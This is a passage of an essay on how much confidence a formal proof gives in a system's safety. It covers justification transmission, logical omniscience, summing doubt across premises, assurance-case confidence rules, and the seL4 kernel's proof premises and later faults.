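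Wright says that in such cases the support for the premise fails to transmit to the conclusion. Anyone entitled to believe that Jones voted is also entitled to believe that there is an election, but they did not get the second entitlement from the first. Wright thinks Moore's proof has the same defect. The experience of seeing a hand supports "here is a hand" only for someone who already has reason to believe in a material world.

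Whether an argument transmits support to its conclusion depends on the evidence for its premises as well as on its form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. The argument "This girl looks just like Jessica, so she is Jessica, so she is not Jocelyn" gives no support to its conclusion. If the evidence is instead that the girl's passport names her as Jessica, the same inference supports the conclusion.

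Wright has since put the idea as a test, by which an argument can extend someone's knowledge only if they could accept the evidence for its premises while keeping an open mind about its conclusion. *So, Was Moore Basically Right?* (Wright 2025) describes a school physics experiment that is worthless if the apparatus leaks. Pupils have attached the clamps, perhaps carelessly, and the teacher hasn't checked them. The teacher cannot reasonably claim that the readings confirm the hypothesis while keeping an open mind about whether the apparatus leaked. Inferring from the readings that the clamps were tight would be even worse.

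James Pryor disagrees about Moore, though not about every case of this kind. His 2004 paper, also available in French as *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, distinguishes two ways evidence can depend on a background condition. On a conservative view, the evidence supports a claim only if one has prior reason to believe the condition holds, while on a liberal view it is enough to have no reason to think the condition fails.

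On Pryor's liberal view of perception, seeing a hand is enough by itself to give Moore some reason to believe he has one, and this reason also supports the conclusion that there is an external world. Pryor thinks Moore's argument fails only as persuasion. People who doubt the external world will also distrust what they seem to see, so they won't accept the premise.

Pryor's examples show that whether someone needs separate evidence for an assumption can vary with the case. A student who follows a proof of Pythagoras' theorem has to understand it, but doesn't need separate evidence of understanding it. A driver who plans to walk to parking space 15 and drive home needs some reason to think the car is still there. An inspector who relies on a machine-checked proof is more like the driver. Nobody reads hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, so the inspector needs some reason to trust the checker.

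Roger White's objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a liberal view harder to hold. Suppose somebody wants to rule out being a handless brain in a vat that hallucinates a hand. This hypothesis predicts that they will seem to see a hand, so that experience can't be evidence against it. Philosophers still dispute whether this defeats Pryor's position, but the reasoning applies directly to instruments.

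Suppose the plant's thermometer has a one in a hundred chance of being stuck at 480 kelvin, and a working thermometer shows 480 one time in five. An engineer sees 480 on the display and reasons that the thermometer is correctly showing 480, so it is not stuck. Out of 1,000 readings, 10 come from a stuck thermometer, and all 10 are 480. The other 990 come from a working thermometer, and 198 of them are 480. So the thermometer is working for 198 of the 208 readings of 480.

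The credence that the thermometer is working and the coolant is at 480 has therefore risen from 0.198 to 0.952. This claim implies that the thermometer is not stuck, but the credence that it is not stuck has fallen from 0.99 to 0.952. An engineer who recorded a year of such readings as 365 successful checks would not have tested whether the thermometer was stuck. Putting it in boiling water would test this, because a stuck thermometer would still show 480.

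The circular reasoning is harder to notice when the conclusion is that the plant is safe. The controller's proof assumes that the core has no hot spots that the thermometer would miss. Suppose the engineers believe this only because the plant has run for years without an accident. That record supports the premise by way of the conclusion. It suggests that the plant is safe, and a safe plant is less likely to have hidden hot spots.

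Wright's soccer example has a similar structure. A crowd watches a player kick the ball between the posts and the team celebrate. This is evidence of a goal, and a goal implies that a game is going on. But the scene would show that a game was going on even if the referee disallowed the goal, so inferring the game from the goal adds no support. Likewise, the plant's record supports its safety directly, and using the record to support a proof's premises does not make it stronger evidence of safety.

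A Bayesian calculation handles this correctly if it uses the record once. In the earlier example, the record multiplied the odds that the plant was safe by twenty, and the proof and the record together left a doubt of about one in 380. If the engineers cite the record in support of the premises and then count it again as separate evidence, they multiply the odds by twenty a second time, and the doubt shrinks to about one in 7,600 without any new evidence.

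### Why an ideal Bayesian learns nothing from a proof

All these calculations assume that a proof gives the inspector new information. In standard probability theory it can't, because every logical truth has a probability of 1 from the start. K is a mathematical fact about a page of code, a specification and a model, all of which the inspector may have had for weeks. An ideal Bayesian would already know whether the code meets its specification.

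Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The gain in confidence from a proof, as calculated earlier, is proportional to the prior doubt about K. An ideal Bayesian has no doubt about K whenever K is true, so a proof adds nothing to its confidence. Strictly speaking, the inspector who gave the new controller's code a 0.6 chance of being correct broke the rules of probability. But that was a sensible estimate for someone who can't work out every mathematical truth, and we need an account of why.

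The statistician I. J. Good accepted that such probabilities can change through thought alone. He called them evolving, and later dynamic, probabilities. One of his main examples was chess, where both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, so the outcome under best play is in principle settled. A player still has to judge how likely a move is to win, and revises that judgement by looking further ahead. On this view, somebody who has read the code but not yet worked out what it does can reasonably assign a probability like 0.6.

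Good's proposal allows for these changes but doesn't specify the rules a person should follow between one calculation and the next. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), changed what the rules apply to. He counts as possible anything that a person does not know to be false. A person can know one statement and know that it implies a second, yet not know the second because they have never drawn the inference. For the inspector, faulty code remains a possibility until somebody finishes the proof. The inspector then learns something new and can update on it in the usual way.

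Daniel Garber approached the problem through the history of physics. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the new theory. The observation was old, so the only new information was that the theory implied it. The bare update cannot explain why learning this raised confidence in the theory. Everyone was already certain of the shift, so d, the probability that the theory was true and the shift unreal, was zero, and the update would have left every credence unchanged.

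In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber treats "the theory implies the shift" as a separate proposition that can have any credence between 0 and 1. His reasoners still know the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", and they must give zero probability to the theory and the implication both being true while the shift is unreal. Garber showed that, within these limits, learning the implication can raise the credence in the theory. Later critics pointed out that he had not shown when it should.

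The tables for the two controllers already used Garber's method, since they gave K its own credence. The method also allows for the earlier examples, in which credence in the consultant's model falls when its implication comes to light, credence in the thermometer stays the same, and credence in general relativity rises. It does not determine how to choose a number like 0.6.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a partial answer. It describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as a separate process proves theorems. The probabilities work like market prices. Each trader is a rule that a computer can run reasonably quickly, and it can buy or sell shares in a statement, which pay out 1 if the statement is true. The program sets its prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a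 limited loss.

This condition implies that the probabilities converge and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability. It also implies that the program learns to recognise patterns among theorems long before anyone proves the individual cases. Where the program can find no usable pattern, as with very remote digits of pi, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth.

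The program is far too slow to run on real problems. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so they put almost no limit on the probabilities it assigns today to claims about one page of code. But the inspector can still use the idea of learning from patterns. If engineers have finished proofs for ten similar controllers and found a fault in four of them along the way, 0.6 is a reasonable credence that the eleventh has no fault.

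## Adding up doubt across many premises

So far, *a* has stood for the credence that all the premises are true. In practice, an inspector judges the premises separately: the thermometer, then the converter, then the relay, and so on. The five premises of the controller's proof break up into perhaps twenty smaller ones, and the proof of a larger system can rest on dozens. Somebody then has to combine these separate credences into a single value for *a*.

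### The sum of the doubts

In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises:

doubt(conclusion) ≤ doubt(premise 1) + … + doubt(premise n)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Suppes in 1966, but the theorem is usually named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, who built a probability logic on it. The proof is short. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of each premise's chance of being false, because the sum counts every case with two false premises twice.

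In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) illustrates the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. If their lengths represent the credences in two premises, the overlap represents the credence that both are true. The doubt that both are true is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the doubts in the two premises (0.1 and 0.2).

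The theorem applies only where true premises guarantee the conclusion. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80 per cent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis tournament, being equally sure that Mary will beat John and that John will beat Sue sets no minimum on how sure one must be that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if both predictions are true.

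Engineers often use the theorem in the form of a Fréchet bound. The credence that n statements are all true is at least the sum of their individual credences minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the lowest of those credences.

Suppose the controller's proof has 20 premises and the inspector gives each a credence of 0.99. The doubts sum to 0.20, so a lies between 0.80 and 0.99. It is 0.80 if no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, it is 0.99^20, or about 0.818. It reaches 0.99 only if the premises are either all true or all false.

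An inspector who can't tell whether the premises are independent therefore loses less than two points by using the lower bound. The bound is also likely to be cautious, because it is calculated for the case where one false premise guarantees that all the others are true, whereas a careless team usually gets several things wrong at once. When mistakes cluster like this, a is higher, but r, the chance that the plant is safe if a premise is false, is probably lower, because several false premises put the plant in more danger than one does.

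The guarantee weakens as the list of premises grows. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the doubt about the conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about the premises. If the doubt about each premise is 0.01, an argument that needs 100 premises guarantees nothing about its conclusion. The extreme case is a lottery with a million tickets. A person can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose, but the conclusion that every ticket will lose is false.

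The credence that every premise is true is at least one minus the sum of the doubts about each. It is higher than that minimum if the premises are independent, but 100 independent premises at 0.99 each still give only 0.37. To guarantee a credence of 0.99 with 20 premises, the average doubt must be at most 0.0005. The sum must also include doubt about premises that nobody has thought of, which may well be the largest term.

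### Arguments that can spare a premise

Adams and Levine's remedy for long lists of premises is redundancy, which means drawing conclusions that don't depend on every premise. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 Democrats. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the doubts sum to 10. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats relies on all 1,000 answers, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. But the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still hold if 29 of the reports were false.

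A sharper version of the theorem takes account of this by dividing the doubt about each premise by the size of the smallest group that contains the premise and whose removal would break the argument. In the survey such a group has 30 members, so the doubt that at least 600 people are Democrats is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or 0.21. A premise the argument never needs, like the even serial number in the earlier example, adds nothing to the sum.

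If the errors are independent, the doubt is far smaller than 0.21, because we would expect about six wrong reports, and thirty would be extremely unlikely. But independence is an empirical assumption. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but justifies its conclusion only with the help of such an assumption.

The same is true of redundant hardware. Suppose the engineers add a second thermometer to the plant, and the proof now needs only one of the two to be accurate. The doubt about each is 0.01. By the sharper theorem each doubt counts half, so the total doubt is at most 0.01, the same as with one thermometer. If the thermometers fail independently, the total doubt is 0.0001. The improvement comes entirely from independence, so two thermometers from the same faulty batch would provide none.

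### Dwindling probabilities

Almost any long argument can look weak when you multiply the probabilities of its steps. In 2000 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga used this method against historical arguments for the central doctrines of Christianity. Swinburne's *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* presents the objection in six steps, including that God exists, that God would make some kind of revelation, and that Jesus rose from the dead. Plantinga gave the steps probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and their product was 0.35.

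Plantinga's multiplication is correct because he estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps were true. The product is therefore exactly the probability that all six steps are true, whether or not the steps are independent. Inspectors make the mistake he had in mind if they find each of a proof's premises very likely and conclude, without multiplying the probabilities, that the proof very likely applies.

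But the doctrines could be true even if one of the steps is false. Plantinga acknowledged this, and Swinburne complains that he did not pursue it. So 0.35 is only a lower limit on the doctrines' probability, just as a is only a lower limit on the credence in safety.

Swinburne also denies that length by itself makes an argument weak. Suppose a random sample of 90 widgets from a batch of 100 are all red. A credence of 0.9 that the whole batch is red seems reasonable. That conclusion combines ten claims, one for each remaining widget. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of each claim given the sample and the earlier claims, so for the product to be 0.9, these must average more than 0.98. They can be that high because each red widget is evidence that the next one is red.

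Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) and his later paper with Lydia McGrew, *On the historical argument* (2006), raised a further objection. As Lydia McGrew summarises it in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Plantinga confused a prior probability with a posterior one. He treated the probability of God's existence on general background knowledge as a ceiling on the probability of the resurrection. But the historical argument adds specific testimony, and if that testimony supports the resurrection, it also supports everything that the resurrection implies.

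McGrew imagines that she has never heard of Croatia when she gets an email from an Ante Tiric, who lives there and wants to discuss philosophy. Before the email, her credence that there are any Croatians was low. "Ante Tiric is a Croatian who wrote to me" still can't be more probable than "there are Croatians". But the email raises the probability of both, so her old credence in Croatians doesn't limit her new credence in the claim about Ante. The strength of the testimony for the resurrection is disputed, but the McGrews are right about the probabilities.

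Engineers can make the same mistake with a list of premises. Suppose the inspector has judged the 20 premises separately and, treating them as independent, put a at 0.818. The operators then run a full-scale trial, heating the coolant and watching the controller respond. If all the premises are true, the plant is certain to pass. If any premise is false, it has a one in five chance of passing. When it passes, a rises to 0.818/(0.818 + 0.182 × 0.2), or 0.957, and the credence in each premise rises from 0.99 to about 0.998. An inspector who ignores the trial and keeps multiplying the old figures will still get 0.818.

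### Different rules for different arguments

Safety engineers are dissatisfied with these sums for their own reasons. An assurance case may have many levels, with each claim resting on several subclaims. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby passed probabilities up such an argument from the evidence to the top claim. They combined subclaims by either multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. They meant this mainly for less critical systems, where developers might accept somewhat lower confidence in return for less work.

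In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that the figures shrink at every level, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low, almost regardless of the argument. Logically, every subclaim must be true, but engineers may have different reasons for including several subclaims, so Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the rule to fit the reason. They consider all the ways a claim could be false and estimate how much of the resulting doubt the subclaims remove.

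Their rules give very different results for the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| All needed, each building on the last | Product of conditional confidences (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.761 |
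| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| They cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the risk | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

An assessor who picks the wrong row will make a far larger error than one who misjudges a subclaim by a few points.

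The last row is for diverse evidence. Suppose engineers claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing gives them 95 per cent confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both miss a problem is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which leaves 99.5 per cent confidence.

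That calculation has a side condition, that the methods are diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in this condition. With 90 per cent confidence, the result is about 89.5 per cent. They conclude that diversity adds little when the condition is doubtful. But 89.5 per cent is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, and static analysis can't have made the code worse.

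The multiplication gives this result because it assumes no confidence at all in the claim if the side condition fails. If the only doubt is about independence, the tests still support the claim at 95 per cent in that case, and the total is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent. So 89.5 per cent is a lower limit of the same kind as Plantinga's 0.35. (Independence is also hard to establish, particularly for a proof and a test campaign that share a premise.)

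For separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence that the system handles each one, weighted by its share of the risk. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, a second alone for 30 per cent, and everything else, including both together, for 10 per cent. Confidence that the system handles these cases is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively. The weighted average is 54 + 28.5 + 8, or 90.5 per cent. Multiplying by 99 per cent confidence in a side condition reduces this to 89.6 per cent.

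The figure of 90.5 per cent is right if the question is whether the system will cope with whichever hazard comes next. It is too high for the claim that the system can cope with all of them, because confidence in that claim cannot exceed the 80 per cent given to one of its parts. By the Fréchet bounds, confidence that all three subclaims are true lies between 65 and 80 per cent.

A proof always needs all its premises, so the rules at the top of the table are still the right ones for estimating *a*. Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidences for arguments of this kind. Their example is a claim that operators will take a dangerous AI function offline within a week, which requires them to detect an attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. With confidences of 48, 81 and 56 per cent, each conditional on success in the earlier steps, the product is about 22 per cent, whereas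 adding the doubts would have given zero.

### Numbers that hide a weak premise

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), had already examined twelve methods of this sort in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They changed a few inputs in the inventors' published examples and got implausible results from nine of the twelve. They could not reproduce a worked example for two of the others, and the example for the third did not lend itself to variation.

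In one test they extended a published argument to cover 21 hazards, 20 of which had formal verification as evidence. They then supposed that the verification for one hazard was almost worthless. The method's sufficiency score for the whole argument fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, so the argument still passed. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.079.

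Another method combined confidence that engineers had eliminated the listed hazards with confidence that the list was complete. In the published example, confidence that the list was complete was 85 per cent, and the resulting confidence in safety was 89.5 per cent. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85 per cent to 0.1 per cent, meaning the list almost certainly had gaps, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent.

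Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their numbers come only after reviewers have looked for objections to the case and decided whether the argument is sound. Reviewers would never accept a subclaim with almost no support as true. For the list of hazards, their method multiplies 90 per cent by 85 per cent to get 76.5 per cent, so doubts about the list do lower the result. If one of those figures were 0.1 per cent, the result would be below 0.1 per cent. That seems too low as a credence, because a missing hazard might be rare or harmless, but it errs on the safe side.

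The answer is less convincing for moderately weak subclaims. Suppose reviewers have 99 per cent confidence in 19 subclaims and 80 per cent in another, which they might still reasonably accept. The average is about 98 per cent, but the credence that all 20 are true is at most 80 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the older product and sum-of-doubts rules as supplements for finding such weak points. For a proof, these rules are more than supplements, because one false premise is enough to make the proof inapplicable.

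Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss how relabelling subclaims can raise their average confidence. Two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the first is divided into ten parts, each given 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. They call the example contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally and the confidence in each part would change with the division. Weighting subclaims by risk seems a more reliable solution. If the ten parts together carry the half of the risk that the original subclaim covered, the average stays at 72.5 per cent regardless of the number of parts.

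Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint was that nobody had shown such figures to be trustworthy. They wanted to know whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems that score well have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no such data. They recommend their numbers for comparing arguments and deciding where to focus effort, a more modest use that is easier to defend.

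### Which premise to check first

An engineer with a limited budget wants to know which check will reduce the doubt about safety most for each day of work. Adams's theorem needs one addition for this, because a false premise matters only as far as it endangers the plant. Let dᵢ be the doubt about premise i, and let rᵢ be the chance that the plant is safe even if premise i is false. With the code proved correct, the plant can be unsafe only if some premise is false, and adding up the cases as before gives

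doubt(safety) ≤ d₁(1 − r₁) + … + dₙ(1 − rₙ)

Each term is the most that one premise can add to the total doubt. The value of checking a premise is the reduction in its term divided by the work the check takes. In the following invented figures for the controller, the engineers repair any fault that a check reveals, so the remaining doubt is the chance that a fault exists and the check missed it.

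| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Chance of danger if false | Days | Reduction per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the thermometer | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Have outsiders review the specification | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.0024 |
| Run the proof through a second checker | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.00024 |

The specification contributes twice as much doubt as the thermometer, 0.04 against 0.02, but the engineers should start with the thermometer because recalibrating it takes only a day. They should turn to the specification next and leave the second proof checker for last, since even a perfect check could remove less than 0.001 of doubt.

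This calculation depends on the repairs. If nobody acts on a check, it doesn't raise confidence on average, because the possible bad news exactly balances the possible good news. If recalibration finds that the thermometer reads low and the operators leave it in place, the inspector's confidence in safety should fall.

When several premises share a source, the source itself needs examining. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The weakest part is the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, and the original argument merely assumes that it works. The oracle is hard to inspect directly, so they look at the specification from which engineers derive both the program and the oracle. In their model, requiring evidence that the specification is testable before any testing begins cuts the chance that an incorrect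 program passes from 33 to 13 per cent. They admit that they made up the input numbers, but the strategy doesn't depend on them. If ten of the controller's twenty premises come from one analysis of the plant's hazards, a review of that analysis can reduce ten terms of the sum at once.

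## The seL4 operating-system kernel

The shutdown controller is invented, so its history can't show whether the inspector's credences were sensible. seL4 is real and has a long record. Its developers finished a machine-checked proof of its C code on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. They also published the proof's premises, and their release notes show that some of these were false.

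A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers, file systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel itself does little more than allocate memory and processor time, pass messages and isolate programs from one another. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and grants certain rights over it. For seL4, let C be the claim that no program can crash the kernel, or read or change another program's data without permission.

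### From the specification to the C code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel in three layers. The top layer, the abstract specification, defines what each request to the kernel does but not how. The middle layer, the executable specification, adds algorithms and data structures. The bottom layer is 8,700 lines of handwritten C code.

The 2010 version of *seL4* uses the scheduler, which decides what runs next, to show how the layers differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) that is ready to run. The executable specification has it search queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and tightly packed data.

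The proof shows that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that the lower layer never does anything the upper one forbids. To prove this, the team defined which states of the two layers correspond. They showed that whenever the layers start in corresponding states and the lower one takes a step, the upper one can take a step that leads to a corresponding state. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification, and this is the proved fact K. The model allows user programs to do anything with the memory they can reach, so K covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

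Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every call to the kernel. One example is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The whole proof was 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest were spent on tools and research. Designing and writing the kernel itself took 2.2 person-years.

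The team later added proofs of security. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team's account of using seL4 in aircraft, explains the two main properties. Integrity means a component can't change data unless the system's access policy allows it. Confidentiality means a component can't learn anything about another without permission. The paper also describes a proof that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it, which lets engineers reason about a short policy instead of tens of thousands of capabilities.

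### Defects found by use and by proof

Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Most of these were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or changes made in one place and forgotten in another. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of code checked for zero. Klein and colleagues report that many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The earlier proof linking the two specifications had already led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them related to bugs in the design or its algorithms.

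These figures suggest that the prior credence that seL4's code met its specification should have been close to zero, since 144 defects remained after people had started using it. That prior is even lower than the new controller's, which was already lower than the mature controller's. The figures don't show that testing finds only a tenth of the defects in a kernel, because student projects are not a systematic test campaign.

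Because the doubt about the code was close to 1, the proof could raise confidence in safety by almost the full difference that correct code makes. That difference is probably large, since even a small kernel can be unsafe. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels (QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx). The team also repaired the 144 defects, so the work made the kernel safer as well as raising confidence in it.

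### The premises in 2009

Klein and colleagues assumed that five things were correct.

- The compiler, GCC, translates the C code correctly, and the proof interprets the C language in the same way as the compiler.
- The 600 lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's instructions, do their job. This includes saving and restoring the processor's registers when it switches between programs.
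- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel into a correct initial state. The theorem applies only from then on.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Caches hold fast copies of memory, and the kernel sometimes has to order the processor to write a copy back or discard it.
- The hardware works as the model predicts.

The model contains no caches, so the proof assumes that an instruction to clean a cache has no effect on the memory that the C code uses. Klein and colleagues point out that this holds only if the kernel issues those instructions correctly, and that they relied on ordinary testing to check this.

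Another weak point is how the proof models the kernel's own use of memory. The processor translates every address before it reaches memory, but the proof assumes a simple, flat memory. The team justified this assumption by proving a set of conditions on how the kernel behaves. However, the logic did not guarantee that the set was complete, and the team says openly in seL4's list of premises that readers must trust that it is.

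The current list also includes a premise about devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards do. Such a device could overwrite the kernel. The premise is an environmental assumption in Murray and van Oorschot's sense, because builders can leave such devices out or verify their drivers.

### Checking the binary instead of trusting the compiler

The seL4 team has done most to remove the first of the five premises. It kept GCC and checked the compiler's output for one program, the kernel, instead of proving that a compiler translates every program correctly, as CompCert's developers did. After GCC has compiled the kernel, an automatic tool tries to prove that the resulting machine code behaves as the C code does in the correctness proof. If GCC has made a mistake that matters, no such proof exists and the check should fail.

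The tool compares the machine code with the meaning given to the C code in the proof, so the check should also catch cases where the compiler is based on a different interpretation of C. Where the check has succeeded, nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces together.

They do have to trust the tool. It uses two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, and two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the team says offer less assurance than the proof assistants. The check also needs an accurate model of the processor's instructions. Even so, a compiler error now goes undetected only if GCC mistranslates the kernel and the tool wrongly accepts the result. Suppose GCC has a 0.02 chance of mistranslating the kernel, and the tool has a 0.01 chance of accepting the result if it does. The check then reduces the chance of an undetected compiler error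 from 0.02 to 0.0002.

Compilers do make such errors. On RISC-V machines, GCC 14.2 mistranslated seL4_Yield, the call a thread uses to give up the processor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix.

### What each platform still assumes

Neither the binary check nor the security proofs cover every processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two newer results from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for a real-time version of the kernel on RISC-V in June 2026 and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August. Hypervisor mode is a processor mode for running whole guest operating systems.

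| Platform | C code meets specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes, by one account | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

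Only the RISC-V entry is uncertain. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the university group that created the kernel, reports a proof of correct compilation for RISC-V, but the Foundation's list doesn't mention one.

The meaning of "seL4 is verified" depends on the hardware. Users must assume that the compiler is correct on x86, but not on 32-bit Arm. The x86 version also has no proof of integrity, and its proof leaves out the fast path, which is optimised code for the most common messages. No platform has a proof for a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once.

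Even a change of settings can leave a user with a kernel that the proof doesn't cover. The proofs used to depend on details such as the memory addresses of a board's devices, so a verification expert had to update them for each new board. At one time they held for only five platforms, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). The foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports that by November 2025 every Arm board that seL4 supports had a verified configuration.

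The proof still assumes the other four premises from 2009 on every platform, though the assembly code on Arm has shrunk to about 340 lines. The team once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code, and other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. These premises could therefore be proved in principle, but nobody has yet combined such results with seL4's proof.

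### Faults found after the proof

The kernel's developers publish the security faults they fix. The security faults below, and two smaller faults that relate to the specification, come from the seL4 Foundation's release notes, *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) and *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Fixed | Fault | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | An interrupt for an unattached virtual processor crashed the kernel | Unverified configuration (Arm, several cores) |
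| July 2024 | A cache operation on a page without write access crashed the kernel | Unverified configuration (64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode) |
| July 2024 | Programs that bypassed the cache could see the old contents of cleared memory | Cache premise |
| November 2025 | Wrong records of virtual processors crashed the kernel | Unverified configuration (x86 virtualisation) |
| November 2025 | The kernel could undo a change to a virtual timer | Specification or hardware interface |
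| March 2026 | A thread that enabled floating-point arithmetic for itself had to wait for it | Possibly the specification |
| July 2026 | A cache operation on an unmapped page crashed the kernel | Cache premise, in verified configurations |
| July 2026 | One guest system could overwrite a register value belonging to another | Context-switching premise, in verified configurations |
| July 2026 | A guest and its manager could run their own code inside the kernel | Unverified configuration (x86 virtualisation) |

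Work on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm helped to reveal the virtual timer fault. Two people found it independently, at least one of them during that work. The proof that the code met its specification on that platform was already complete but had not exposed the fault, and the release notes don't explain why. If the proof covered the affected code, either the specification described the same wrong behaviour or the fault lay in the register handling that the proof assumes is correct.

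None of these entries is a known failure of the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. This is good evidence that Isabelle's checker is sound and that the team modelled the C language well.

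It is weaker evidence for C, because the count of zero depends on how the developers classify faults. The cache crash of July 2026 happened because the kernel ran a cache operation on a page without checking whether the page was still mapped. The developers attribute this to the cache premise. By the terms of the theorem they are right, since in the model the operation is harmless and the check unnecessary. But the proof was meant to guarantee that the kernel never crashes if its premises hold, and a crash affects the machine's owner in the same way whichever part was at fault.

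The number of known faults also depends on how hard people look. Developers found several of the issues fixed in July 2026 while working on new proofs. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. More audits will probably find more faults, mostly in the premises and the unverified configurations, where most of the earlier ones were, so a reviewer with little time should start there.

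### Putting numbers on the cache premise

Suppose an assessor in early 2026 is considering a 32-bit Arm system without hypervisor mode. The assessor takes every premise as true except the one about caches, and gives that one a credence of a = 0.9. The chance that C is true if the cache premise is false, r, depends on how the engineers set up the system.

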